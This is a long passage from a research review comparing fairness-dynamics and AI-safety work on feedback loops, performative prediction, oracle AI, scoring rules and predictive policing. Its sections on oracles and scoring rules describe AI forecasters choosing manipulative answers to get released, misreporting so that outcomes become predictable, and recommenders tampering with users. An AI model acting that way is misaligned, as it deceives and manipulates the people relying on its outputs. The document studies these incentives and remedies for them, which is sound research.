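Gohar and colleagues searched for the phrases "long-term fairness", "dynamic fairness", "static fairness", "non-static fairness" and "sequential fairness". A safety paper on a system that changes its own data would probably contain none of them. Gohar and colleagues also followed citations to and from well-known papers, but this finds safety research only if someone in the fairness literature has already made the link. A citation gap in a field's papers can therefore carry over into its surveys, and then into later papers.

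Pagan and colleagues had a better chance of finding safety work because their search terms included "feedback loop", "feedback" and "machine learning", in various combinations with terms for algorithmic bias and fairness. They collected 75 papers that mentioned feedback effects and machine learning, then kept the 24 that studied feedback loops in automated decisions. Several of the 24 are about recommender systems and public opinion, so the search reached beyond fairness in the strict sense. But it shared three starting papers with Gohar and colleagues' search, so the two results are not independent.

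Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do not describe a search, but they clearly read widely. Their references include a 1928 book on economic forecasting by Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, as well as works on philosophy, sociology and European competition law. They also list relevant perspectives that their framework leaves out, such as Ian Hacking's work on how classifying people changes the categories, but AI safety is not among them. A narrow choice of keywords probably doesn't explain this omission.

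Yet papers on fairness dynamics also omit closely related work from their own field. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a section on data feedback loops but do not cite Pagan and colleagues' classification of them, and neither do Gohar and colleagues. Mendler-Dünner wrote a 2024 paper with Joachim Baumann, one of the classification's two lead authors. She very probably knew of the classification, so selection explains its absence from the reference list better than ignorance does. Some safety papers may be missing for the same reason.

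### What the fairness surveys do cite from AI safety

The landmark count misses a few citations between the fields. In a section with "reward hacking" in its title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues on feedback loops in language models. They read it as an illustration that a model's influence on its surroundings can encourage reward hacking, with harmful side effects that a test of accuracy would not reveal.

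Personal contact probably contributed to this citation. Pan's co-authors include a researcher from each community. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner thank one of them, Meena Jagadeesan, as a collaborator on the work that their survey is based on. The other, Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The survey first appeared in October 2023, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner must have added the reference in a later revision.

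The same survey suggests borrowing methods from research on safe exploration. Trying out a model on people can harm them, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose limiting such experiments and recommend a 2015 review of safe reinforcement learning as a starting point. That review predates most of the safety landmarks and comes from mainstream machine learning, so citing it is weak evidence of contact with the safety community. The survey mentions reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, which are three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but does not cite that paper.

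Gohar and colleagues cite safety-related work to criticize reinforcement learning, which many of the methods they review use to keep recommender systems fair over time. They warn that such a system may manipulate its users' opinions and preferences to keep them engaged, and cite a 2023 paper on "user tampering" by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans. Kasirzadeh also co-authored the two reviews of safety and ethics papers described earlier, which makes her a plausible bridge author. The user tampering paper appeared at AIES, an ethics conference that Gohar and colleagues searched. Fairness researchers could thus find a safety idea more easily once it was published at one of their own venues.

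The surveys contain more citations between the two fields if AI safety is defined broadly. Pagan and colleagues cite several works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. They suggest adapting defences against data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, to feedback loops in which a model's decisions distort that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite research on backdoors, hidden signals in training data that trigger a chosen output. They use it to support a theory of how users, such as gig workers, could coordinate changes to their own data to shift a platform's model in their favour.

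Both are clear cases of borrowing a method. If AI safety includes all research on robustness, fairness dynamics researchers already draw on it. Under the narrower definition used here, they are drawing on computer security, which the safety community also draws on.

### What the safety agenda cites from fairness

Critch and Krueger's list has more than 200 entries, and four of them are about algorithmic fairness. One is a workshop, and the other three are papers on static questions, such as how to treat similar people similarly and how to equalise error rates between groups. None is about how decisions affect a population over time.

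Moritz Hardt is named on all four entries, which concern static fairness. Critch and Krueger also cite two papers by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan on how robots should interpret human instructions and behaviour. They evidently knew of all three researchers, but they do not cite *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, which Hardt, Milli and Dragan wrote with a fourth author. That paper came out the year before the agenda and concerns people who respond strategically to a decision rule.

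The omission of Liu and colleagues' paper also matters to anyone who uses the agenda as a guide to fairness. Liu and colleagues had shown two years earlier that meeting the equal opportunity test can leave a disadvantaged group worse off. Critch and Krueger cite the paper that introduced the test to machine learning, but not the one that found this problem.

In their introduction, Critch and Krueger class fairness, accountability and transparency as present-day ethics problems that mostly pose no direct physical danger, and so fall outside what people usually call AI safety. They add that these problems could become matters of human survival if AI systems gain much more influence over the world, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public today. In their preface, they cite a 2019 article on connecting near-term and long-term concerns about AI as background for the observation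 that most work relevant to human survival also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics. They welcome this overlap as a possible basis for collaboration.

### Passages where a citation would have fitted

In several places, authors discuss the other field's topic without citing its work.

The best example in Critch and Krueger's agenda concerns rules for registering and auditing developers with large amounts of computing power. They compare a published limit on computing power to a speed limit, where most drivers travel at or just below the limit. Developers might likewise acquire just too little hardware to trigger an audit, and regulators should expect this when they set the threshold. Strategic classification studies this problem. In its standard model, people who know the decision rule change their features whenever a better result is worth the change, and the decision-maker chooses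 a rule with that response in mind. Critch and Krueger give no reference for their point. They may have thought it needed none, but the existing theory could have helped a reader work out where to set the threshold.

A second example comes from Critch and Krueger's discussion of whether people can keep a stable role in an economy full of AI systems. They imagine a business owner, Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that study how search engines rank pages, so she hires one too, first for the layout, then for the headlines and finally for all the writing. Critch and Krueger ask how Alice comes to be replaced. A fairness dynamics researcher would start from the same behaviour but ask how the competition affects the quality of the rankings and who can afford to take part. Their reference for the example is a 2009 article on search-engine optimisation for academic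 papers.

The fairness surveys have similar passages. Gohar and colleagues argue that large language models should stay consistent with the values of different demographic groups and cultures over a long conversation. This is close to a central question of alignment research, but the paper they cite in support is about evaluating the social impact of generative AI.

Both sides also describe one problem as neglected. Critch and Krueger compare their agenda with five earlier ones from the safety literature and criticise four for not directly addressing AI systems that serve several people or organisations at once. Gohar and colleagues write that long-term fairness among parties with competing interests remains largely unexplored. Neither group cites the other field's work on the subject, although some of the four fairness references in Critch and Krueger's agenda deal with how to treat different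 people justly.

Pagan and colleagues come closest to stating which fields they consider relevant. They hope for collaboration with researchers on distribution shift, adversarial machine learning, control theory (the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state) and optimal transport (a way to measure how far apart two distributions are), and they cite work from each field. Their list shows that they were willing to look well outside fairness for help with feedback loops, but that AI safety either did not occur to them or did not seem useful.

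### Comparing directions and dates

The landmark count is zero in both directions. The fairness surveys do cite a few specific safety-related results but do not discuss AI safety as a field, while Critch and Krueger discuss fairness as a field but do not cite its research on dynamics. This fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that ethics papers mention AI safety less often than safety papers mention ethics. Such mentions are a poor measure of attention to fairness dynamics, however, because a safety author can refer to fairness several times without discussing its dynamics.

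The two sides also cite different kinds of non-academic sources. Critch and Krueger cite posts from blogs, the Alignment Forum and a related site. Pagan and colleagues cite newspaper and magazine investigations of biased algorithms, while Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite court decisions and regulators' complaints. A fairness researcher who searched conference proceedings would not find the forum posts.

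There is slight evidence that later fairness documents have more contact with AI safety. Pagan and colleagues' 2023 paper cites no AI safety work in the narrow sense. Gohar and colleagues' 2024 survey and the revised version of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey each cite one such paper, not counting the review of safe reinforcement learning, and both cited papers date from 2023 or 2024. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, may be another case, since it cites *Joint Scoring Rules: Competition Between Agents Avoids Performative Prediction*. Forecasters that can improve their scores by influencing events are also a concern in safety research on oracle AI, which are systems that only answer questions or make forecasts. These examples suggest that fairness researchers encounter AI safety through new papers on a shared technical problem rather than through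 its founding texts. But the examples amount to only one or two references per document, and newer documents have more recent safety papers to cite.

No such comparison is possible for the safety side, because the only safety document in the count dates from 2020. Fairness dynamics was then only a few years old, and two of its six landmarks had appeared that year. A fuller count would need to include later and broader works, such as *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, the 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* by Usman Anwar and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report, and recent surveys of reward hacking. Safety authors may have started to cite fairness dynamics since 2020, but this count would not show it.

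### How much weight the count can bear

Four documents are a very small sample. Even if half of all surveys of fairness dynamics cited at least one of the safety landmarks, there would be about a 13% chance (0.5³) that three surveys chosen at random all cited none. For a single safety agenda, the corresponding chance would be 50%. The documents were also hand-picked, and two of the surveys began from some of the same papers, so the real uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests.

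The choice of landmarks also affects the result. Gohar and colleagues would have scored one if the safety list had included Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper on user tampering, and Critch and Krueger would have scored one if the fairness list had included *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* are general books about advanced AI, so there is little reason to cite either in a survey on lending and hiring. The missing citations to papers on shared technical problems are more telling, especially those to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Krueger and colleagues' paper on systems that shift their own data.

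Like the co-authorship studies, this count has no baseline from two ordinary neighbouring fields. The documents contain only a rough substitute. Pagan and colleagues cite control theory, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite economics and sociology, so these authors do credit other fields when they see a connection. This makes the absence of the safety landmarks somewhat more surprising, but we still don't know how many citations to expect.

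Some influence does not appear in citations. Critch and Krueger cite every eligible safety landmark except Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. But the agenda's lead author, Andrew Critch, thanks 18 people, including Russell, for conversations about existential risk that each included at least three hours without a break. Pagan and colleagues thank Sarah Dean, a co-author of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, for comments on a draft. Each contact was within a single community and is on record only because the authors wrote acknowledgements.

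## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change the event it predicts. If a respected forecaster predicts high inflation, for example, people may buy goods early and drive prices up. Machine-learning researchers study such forecasts as performative prediction, while AI safety researchers came to them through work on oracle AI. The two fields developed much of the same mathematics independently. In December 2022, a group of safety researchers published results on self-fulfilling forecasts and asked readers about related work. By the end of January 2023, they had learned that most of their results had analogues in the performative prediction literature, which was almost three years old. Safety papers have often cited that literature since then, but performative prediction papers rarely cite safety research.

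### The performative prediction framework

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps bring about its own outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model the bank uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's features and outcomes once the bank deploys a model with parameters θ.

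A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z stands for one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The parameters θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data. This leads to two different standards for a good model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. The comparison tests each model on the data that it would itself produce.
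- A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that it produces, compared with every other model on those same data. Retraining on the data returns the same model.

The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ, as with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose announcing a probability p of heads makes the true probability 0.45 + 0.25p. The stable forecast is 0.6, because 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6. The optimal forecast under squared error is 0.65, although heads then comes up only 61.25% of the time. Announcing 0.65 makes the coin slightly easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.2400 to 0.2388.

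Perdomo and colleagues solve the general case, in which a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.5 + μ + ε(p − 0.5). The stable forecast is then 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε). For a biased coin (μ ≠ 0), the two are equal only if the forecast has no influence (ε = 0).

### When retraining converges

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Each new model then changes the data again, so it is not obvious that the process will ever settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does under a condition on three quantities:

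- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The measure of distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best model.

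If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single probability, β and γ are equal, so the condition requires only that a one-point change in the forecast move the true probability by less than one point. In the coin example, it moves by a quarter of a point, so a forecaster who starts at 1.0 and keeps retraining moves to 0.70, then 0.625, then 0.606, and converges to 0.6.

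Retraining can fail to converge when people react more sharply to forecasts. Suppose an event never happens if the forecast is one half or more, and always happens otherwise. The retrained forecast then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The paper also gives counterexamples for losses that lack smoothness or strong convexity, so none of the theorem's assumptions can be dropped.

The theorem has two limits that matter for fairness. It assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, which leaves out lasting changes such as a damaged credit record. Stability also does not imply fairness between groups. A lender's model could be stable because its high interest rates cause the defaults it predicts.

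Later work still focused on stable models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and looks for a stable model through repeated retraining. That assumption is closer to the safety literature, where the forecast itself affects the world.

### Oracle AI and self-fulfilling forecasts

Safety researchers began with a different worry. An AI system that can only answer questions, called an oracle, may be less safe than it seems because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately made worst-case assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and being released earns it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always chooses a manipulative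 answer.

Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity, such as a company's future profit, and the oracle gives an answer.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
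3. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its forecast, so it gains nothing from influencing readers. It therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models this design as two linked diagrams, one for the actual world and one for the world where nobody reads the answer. No path runs from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

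Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because a company whose forecast was published earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

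That company also has a self-consistent forecast of 10.5, since announcing it would produce a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Repeated retraining on the published results would move the forecast toward this figure, from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53. The oracle experiment thus contained a performative prediction problem that meets the later convergence condition, but its designers wanted to remove the forecast's influence from training and did not look for the stable forecast.

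One weakness of the counterfactual design is that anyone who reads the forecast is, by definition, not in the world it describes. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), also point out that several oracles can undo the protection. If two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but must still account for people reading the other's. The pair can therefore still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned of a similar problem and advised users never to ask a second oracle a question after the system hides the first one's answer.

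Forum writers were also discussing this subject in 2019. LessWrong's page on *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine, under 15 October 2019. Readers disagreed about whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Two days later, John Maxwell (2019) replied with *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. The first version of Perdomo and colleagues' paper appeared the following February, so the two communities worked on closely related questions within four months of each other.

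### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. If S(p, q) is the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q, a strictly proper rule satisfies S(q, q) > S(p, q) whenever p differs from q.

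The quadratic score is a common example. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster's score is twice the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability they gave to the event. Suppose the event has a 60% chance and the forecast cannot affect it. Announcing 0.6 then has an expected score of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for announcing 1.0.

Now suppose that announcing p makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. This is the coin again with a stronger influence, and the self-consistent forecast is still 0.6. The expected score works out at 0.4 + 0.2p, so it rises all the way to a forecast of certainty:

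| Announced probability | True probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

The false forecast scores higher because the score rewards predictable events as well as accurate reports. An honest forecast would score 0.68 for an 80% event, which is 0.16 more than for a 60% event. Announcing 1.0 when the true probability is 0.8 lowers the score by 0.08, so the forecaster still gains 0.08 overall.

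Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can affect its outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually not honest. They treat a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's own beliefs once it is public. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. If the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

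When a forecast influences the outcome, a forecaster can nearly always improve their expected score by moving slightly away from the honest forecast. Under a smooth proper score, a very small error lowers the expected score by almost nothing, while a small push towards a more predictable outcome raises it in proportion to the push. An exact 50% forecast is an exception under the quadratic score, since a small push in either direction brings no gain at first.

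Oesterheld and colleagues also found scoring rules for yes-or-no events that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. But these rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, which would be impractical for paying experts and could leave an AI system poorly trained at the probabilities where accuracy matters less. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

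In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true distribution, out of a possible maximum of about 1.41. Forecasts often had a large influence on the outcome in these random cases, so this average is a poor guide to how wrong a real forecaster would be.

### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Several forecasts of the same event may be self-consistent, meaning that each would come true if published. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the quadratic score, the 10% and 90% forecasts each earn 0.82 and the 60% forecast earns 0.52. The score therefore gives the AI no incentive to choose 10% over 90%, although depositors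 would certainly prefer the lower risk.

Retraining would also end at one of the extremes. With the example's reaction function, forecasts that start below 60% fall towards 10%, and those that start above it rise towards 90%. This happens even if nobody intends it and no system is optimizing for a higher score. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because readers react too strongly near 60%. Safety researchers prefer a process like retraining because it does not select the outcome for a purpose, but here a small difference in the starting forecast could still determine whether the bank survives.

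### Would a trained forecaster use its influence?

Theorems about the best-scoring forecast describe what a scoring rule rewards, but a trained system may not learn to maximize that reward. A model trained only on historical data cannot influence the outcomes it is trained on, so manipulating people would not improve its training score. Hudson and Treutlein argue that such a system might learn to report its estimated probabilities, because this takes less computation than working out which report would score best.

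A follow-up post by Treutlein and Hudson, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), studied training methods that improve the forecast while treating the outcome as given. It showed that, under a strictly proper score, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Methods such as repeated retraining can therefore lead to honest forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson warned that this can fail if developers also choose between training methods by their total score, because that rewards methods that influence outcomes.

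*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways for the incentive to return. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or behave differently after deployment, once it can tell that people act on its answers. These routes are plausible, but the argument for them is mostly theoretical. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a direct test, which is to tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts and then ask it what they will do.

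### How the safety researchers found the other literature

Oesterheld and colleagues first published their results on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. Treutlein and Hudson worked on the post during the MATS fellowship programme. Its related-work section cites Armstrong and O'Rourke, research on markets that inform decisions, and a philosopher's work on beliefs that affect their own truth, but no work on performative prediction. The authors wrote that they knew of no earlier work on whether oracles have an incentive to report fixed points, and that they would welcome pointers.

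The early comments are about topics such as human overconfidence and the design of scoring rules. Performative prediction comes up in an update, where the authors say they "recently discovered" the literature and credit Alex Pan. They describe their setting as a special case of performative prediction and say most of their results have analogues there. The follow-up post, dated 28 January 2023, also thanks Alexander Pan. A further note of 30 May announces the paper and says it discusses the relationship in detail. The original post therefore lacked a citation to the other field, which was added after publication as a result of personal contact.

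Pan also co-wrote the 2024 language-model paper that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite in their survey, which makes him the clearest bridge author in this case.

Vocabulary is a more likely reason than distance for the discovery taking so long. The forum post uses "oracle", "fixed point" and "self-fulfilling prophecy", where a machine-learning researcher would have written "performative" and "stable". Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the original performative prediction paper, and Oesterheld and colleagues list Treutlein at the same university in 2023, so distance does not explain the delay.

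Chan (2022) had already connected the two literatures. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, five months before the forum post, Chan proved that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan names Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper as the closest earlier work. The short paper also cites one landmark from the safety list used in the earlier citation count, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and three from the fairness list: *Strategic Classification*, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* and the founding paper on performative prediction. The December post does not mention Chan, though the 2023 paper does.

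Chan's model adds a possible audit, with a penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the original probability. A larger penalty brings the forecaster's best forecast closer to the truth but does not remove the incentive to misreport. Chan's alternative is to pay a fixed fee, much like an expert's salary, and rely on the audit alone. As Chan concedes, this assumes that an auditor can recognise a false forecast, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an algorithm.

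### Later safety work

Hudson extended the problem to forecasts that guide a decision, where a decision-maker asks what would happen under each possible action and then picks one. A single forecaster may give a false forecast for the better action so that the decision-maker chooses a more predictable one.

Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster that steers the decision towards a predictable action then raises everyone's raw score and gains no advantage. Hudson proved that, in equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not. In a toy environment, training with this scoring reduced manipulation.

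Hudson cites Armstrong and O'Rourke together with several papers on performative prediction. In the related-work section, Hudson says that concern about oracles influencing outcomes began with Armstrong and O'Rourke, and that Perdomo and colleagues followed in 2020 with a more rigorous formulation. However, Perdomo and colleagues trace their work to other sources. Their related-work section covers data drift, strategic classification, causal inference, optimisation and reinforcement learning, and does not mention oracle AI.

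Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult a forecaster to decide how to act. He is concerned that an oracle could choose between several self-fulfilling answers, so he proposes that it report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed mathematical rule. If higher forecasts never lower the true probability, and announcing a range has no more extreme effect than announcing the numbers in it, this set is an interval. It runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would reach from there. For example, if announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p, and the event has a 30% chance without any forecast, the oracle would answer "30% to 60%".

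Someone still has to choose the rule that replaces the oracle's choice. Heitzig describes a second version that includes every self-fulfilling value, but he does not settle which version is better. He cites Perdomo and colleagues, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, and Armstrong and O'Rourke, but his discussion of related work does not mention Chan, Hudson or Oesterheld. Another safety paper from the same month, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also lists the founding paper on performative prediction among its references. By 2026, safety authors who wrote about forecasters evidently did not need a forum comment to direct them to that literature.

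### Citations in the other direction

Performative prediction papers seldom return these citations. The only clear exception is *When Predictions Shape Reality*, which cites Hudson's paper. Hudson's paper appeared at AAAI and has "performative prediction" in its title, so a search for the field's name would find it. Pan's paper does not count here because it is not about forecasters' incentives.

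An innocent explanation for part of the imbalance is that the safety papers study a special case of performative prediction, in which the model's output is a probability and the loss is a scoring rule. Researchers who study the general problem have less need to cite this work than safety researchers have to cite theirs. The explanation is weaker for Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, which described forecasts that change their own outcomes, because it appeared more than two years before the term "performative prediction" entered machine learning.

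### Ideas found twice

The safety researchers rediscovered the framework's central ideas before they knew of it:

| Idea | In performative prediction | In research on oracle AI |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast that remains correct once it is public | performatively stable | fixed point |
| The best score, counting the forecast's influence | performatively optimal | usually a misreport |
| Condition for a single self-consistent forecast | sensitivity below γ/β | one-point change moves the outcome by less than a point |

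The two fields' calculations also overlap. If announcing p makes the true probability 0.45 + 0.25p, the formula from Perdomo and colleagues gives 0.65 as the optimal forecast, as does Chan's when the audit penalty is zero. Perdomo's and Oesterheld's groups each derived a limit on the gap between the stable and optimal forecasts. In the example where the forecast has a stronger effect, 0.3 + 0.5p, both limits are 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is analogous to the one Perdomo's group published in 2020.

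The basic idea is older than either community's work on it. As Heitzig points out, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a fixed-point theorem in 1954 to prove that a public forecast can still be correct after people react to it. They were answering economists and philosophers who doubted that public predictions of social events could be correct.

The convergence results for retraining came from machine learning alone. Before 2023, the safety literature had no comparable account of when repeated updates settle, how fast they settle, or how many data points they need. Treutlein and Hudson borrowed the retraining methods and proved a version of the convergence result for forecasters. Safety researchers benefited directly from this borrowing, which gave them a possible way to train a forecaster without rewarding it for manipulation.

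Safety researchers developed the analysis of the forecaster's incentives. In the 2020 framework, the loss is given and the goal is to find a model that performs well on it, usually a performatively optimal one. Oesterheld and colleagues ask which loss would make a capable forecaster report its beliefs, and they consider the same optimum a form of dishonesty. They note one exception in the machine-learning literature, where researchers had already described performatively optimal recommendation algorithms as potentially manipulative.

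The difference in aims also limits what each side can borrow from the other. Perdomo and colleagues can bring the stable and optimal models closer together by adding a penalty term to the loss. In a scoring rule, that penalty would make honest reports suboptimal even when the forecast has no influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), by Juan Perdomo, shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Perdomo then asks whether such predictors are valuable. In the bank run, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both prove accurate, so accuracy alone cannot settle whether a predictor is valuable.

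## Systems that alter their own future data

When a police department uses past arrests to decide where to patrol, it finds more crime in the places it patrols, and the resulting arrests become its next data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed this feedback loop for a fairness conference in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) approached a similar problem from AI safety in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asking whether a learning system will come to exploit its influence over its own data. Krueger and colleagues cite none of the six fairness dynamics landmarks from the earlier citation count, although four had been out for more than a year. Research on language models has since continued both lines of work, mostly without connecting them.

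### The urn model of predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues describe the police loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and sends out one patrol a day. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, labelled with the district where it happened. Each day has two steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the district on the label, and puts the ball back.
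2. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds a ball with that district's label.

A patrol can find crime only where it goes, so the urn gains no information about the other district that day.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime on 50% of its visits to East and 55% of its visits to West. West then has 0.55/1.05, or about 52%, of the crime. But the old arrest records are skewed, so the urn starts with 70 East balls and 30 West balls. The chance of adding an East ball on the first day is 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35, and the chance of adding a West ball is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. About 68% of new records will therefore come from East, so the new data seem to confirm the old data even though East has slightly less crime.

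The error corrects itself slowly. If both records grew at their average rates, they would be equal after about 1.3 million patrols. The patrols would then keep shifting towards West, because West's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of old ones. Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher rate eventually receives nearly all the patrols, however small the difference. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on chance. If each district starts with one ball, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols.

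### Correcting the records

The loop arises because a district with more patrols has more chances to add balls to the urn. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by making each crime found in such a district less likely to be added. When a patrol finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball represents the other district.

If West's share of the urn is p, it gains a ball with probability p × 0.55 × (1 − p), and East gains one with probability (1 − p) × 0.50 × p. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so new records arrive in the ratio 0.55 to 0.50 whatever the urn contains:

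| West's share of the urn | West's share of new records, original rule | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 52% |
| 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 80% | 81% | 52% |
| 90% | 91% | 52% |

The correction changes only the data that go into the system, so a department could use it with commercial software whose workings it cannot see. But it wastes data, because when 90% of the records are from West, the department throws away 90% of its finds there. It also recovers only the rate at which officers find crime, so if they search people more aggressively in one district, the corrected records will still contain that bias.

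Residents' reports can also help, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that reports weaken the loop but cannot remove it without further intervention. If residents' reports add a West ball on 27.5% of days and an East ball on 25%, patrols under the original rule would settle at about 55% in West, close to its 52% share of crime. This assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

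### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Their main example is a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The shift is sometimes desirable. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to change its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

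Their concern is with shifts that a learner exploits in ways its designers did not intend. They distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance.
- It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

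In ordinary machine learning, a model would score better if it memorised the test questions, but researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Krueger and colleagues asked whether incentives to shift data stay hidden when developers change the training method but not the goal.

### Two unit tests

They built two simple tasks, which they call unit tests. In each, a learner can improve its future performance by changing its own data, and it passes if it does not learn to do so.

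The first is a prediction task. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, the intended answers have an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second does worse on the second number but makes the first predictable at the next step, so its average squared error is about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

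The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Agent's previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

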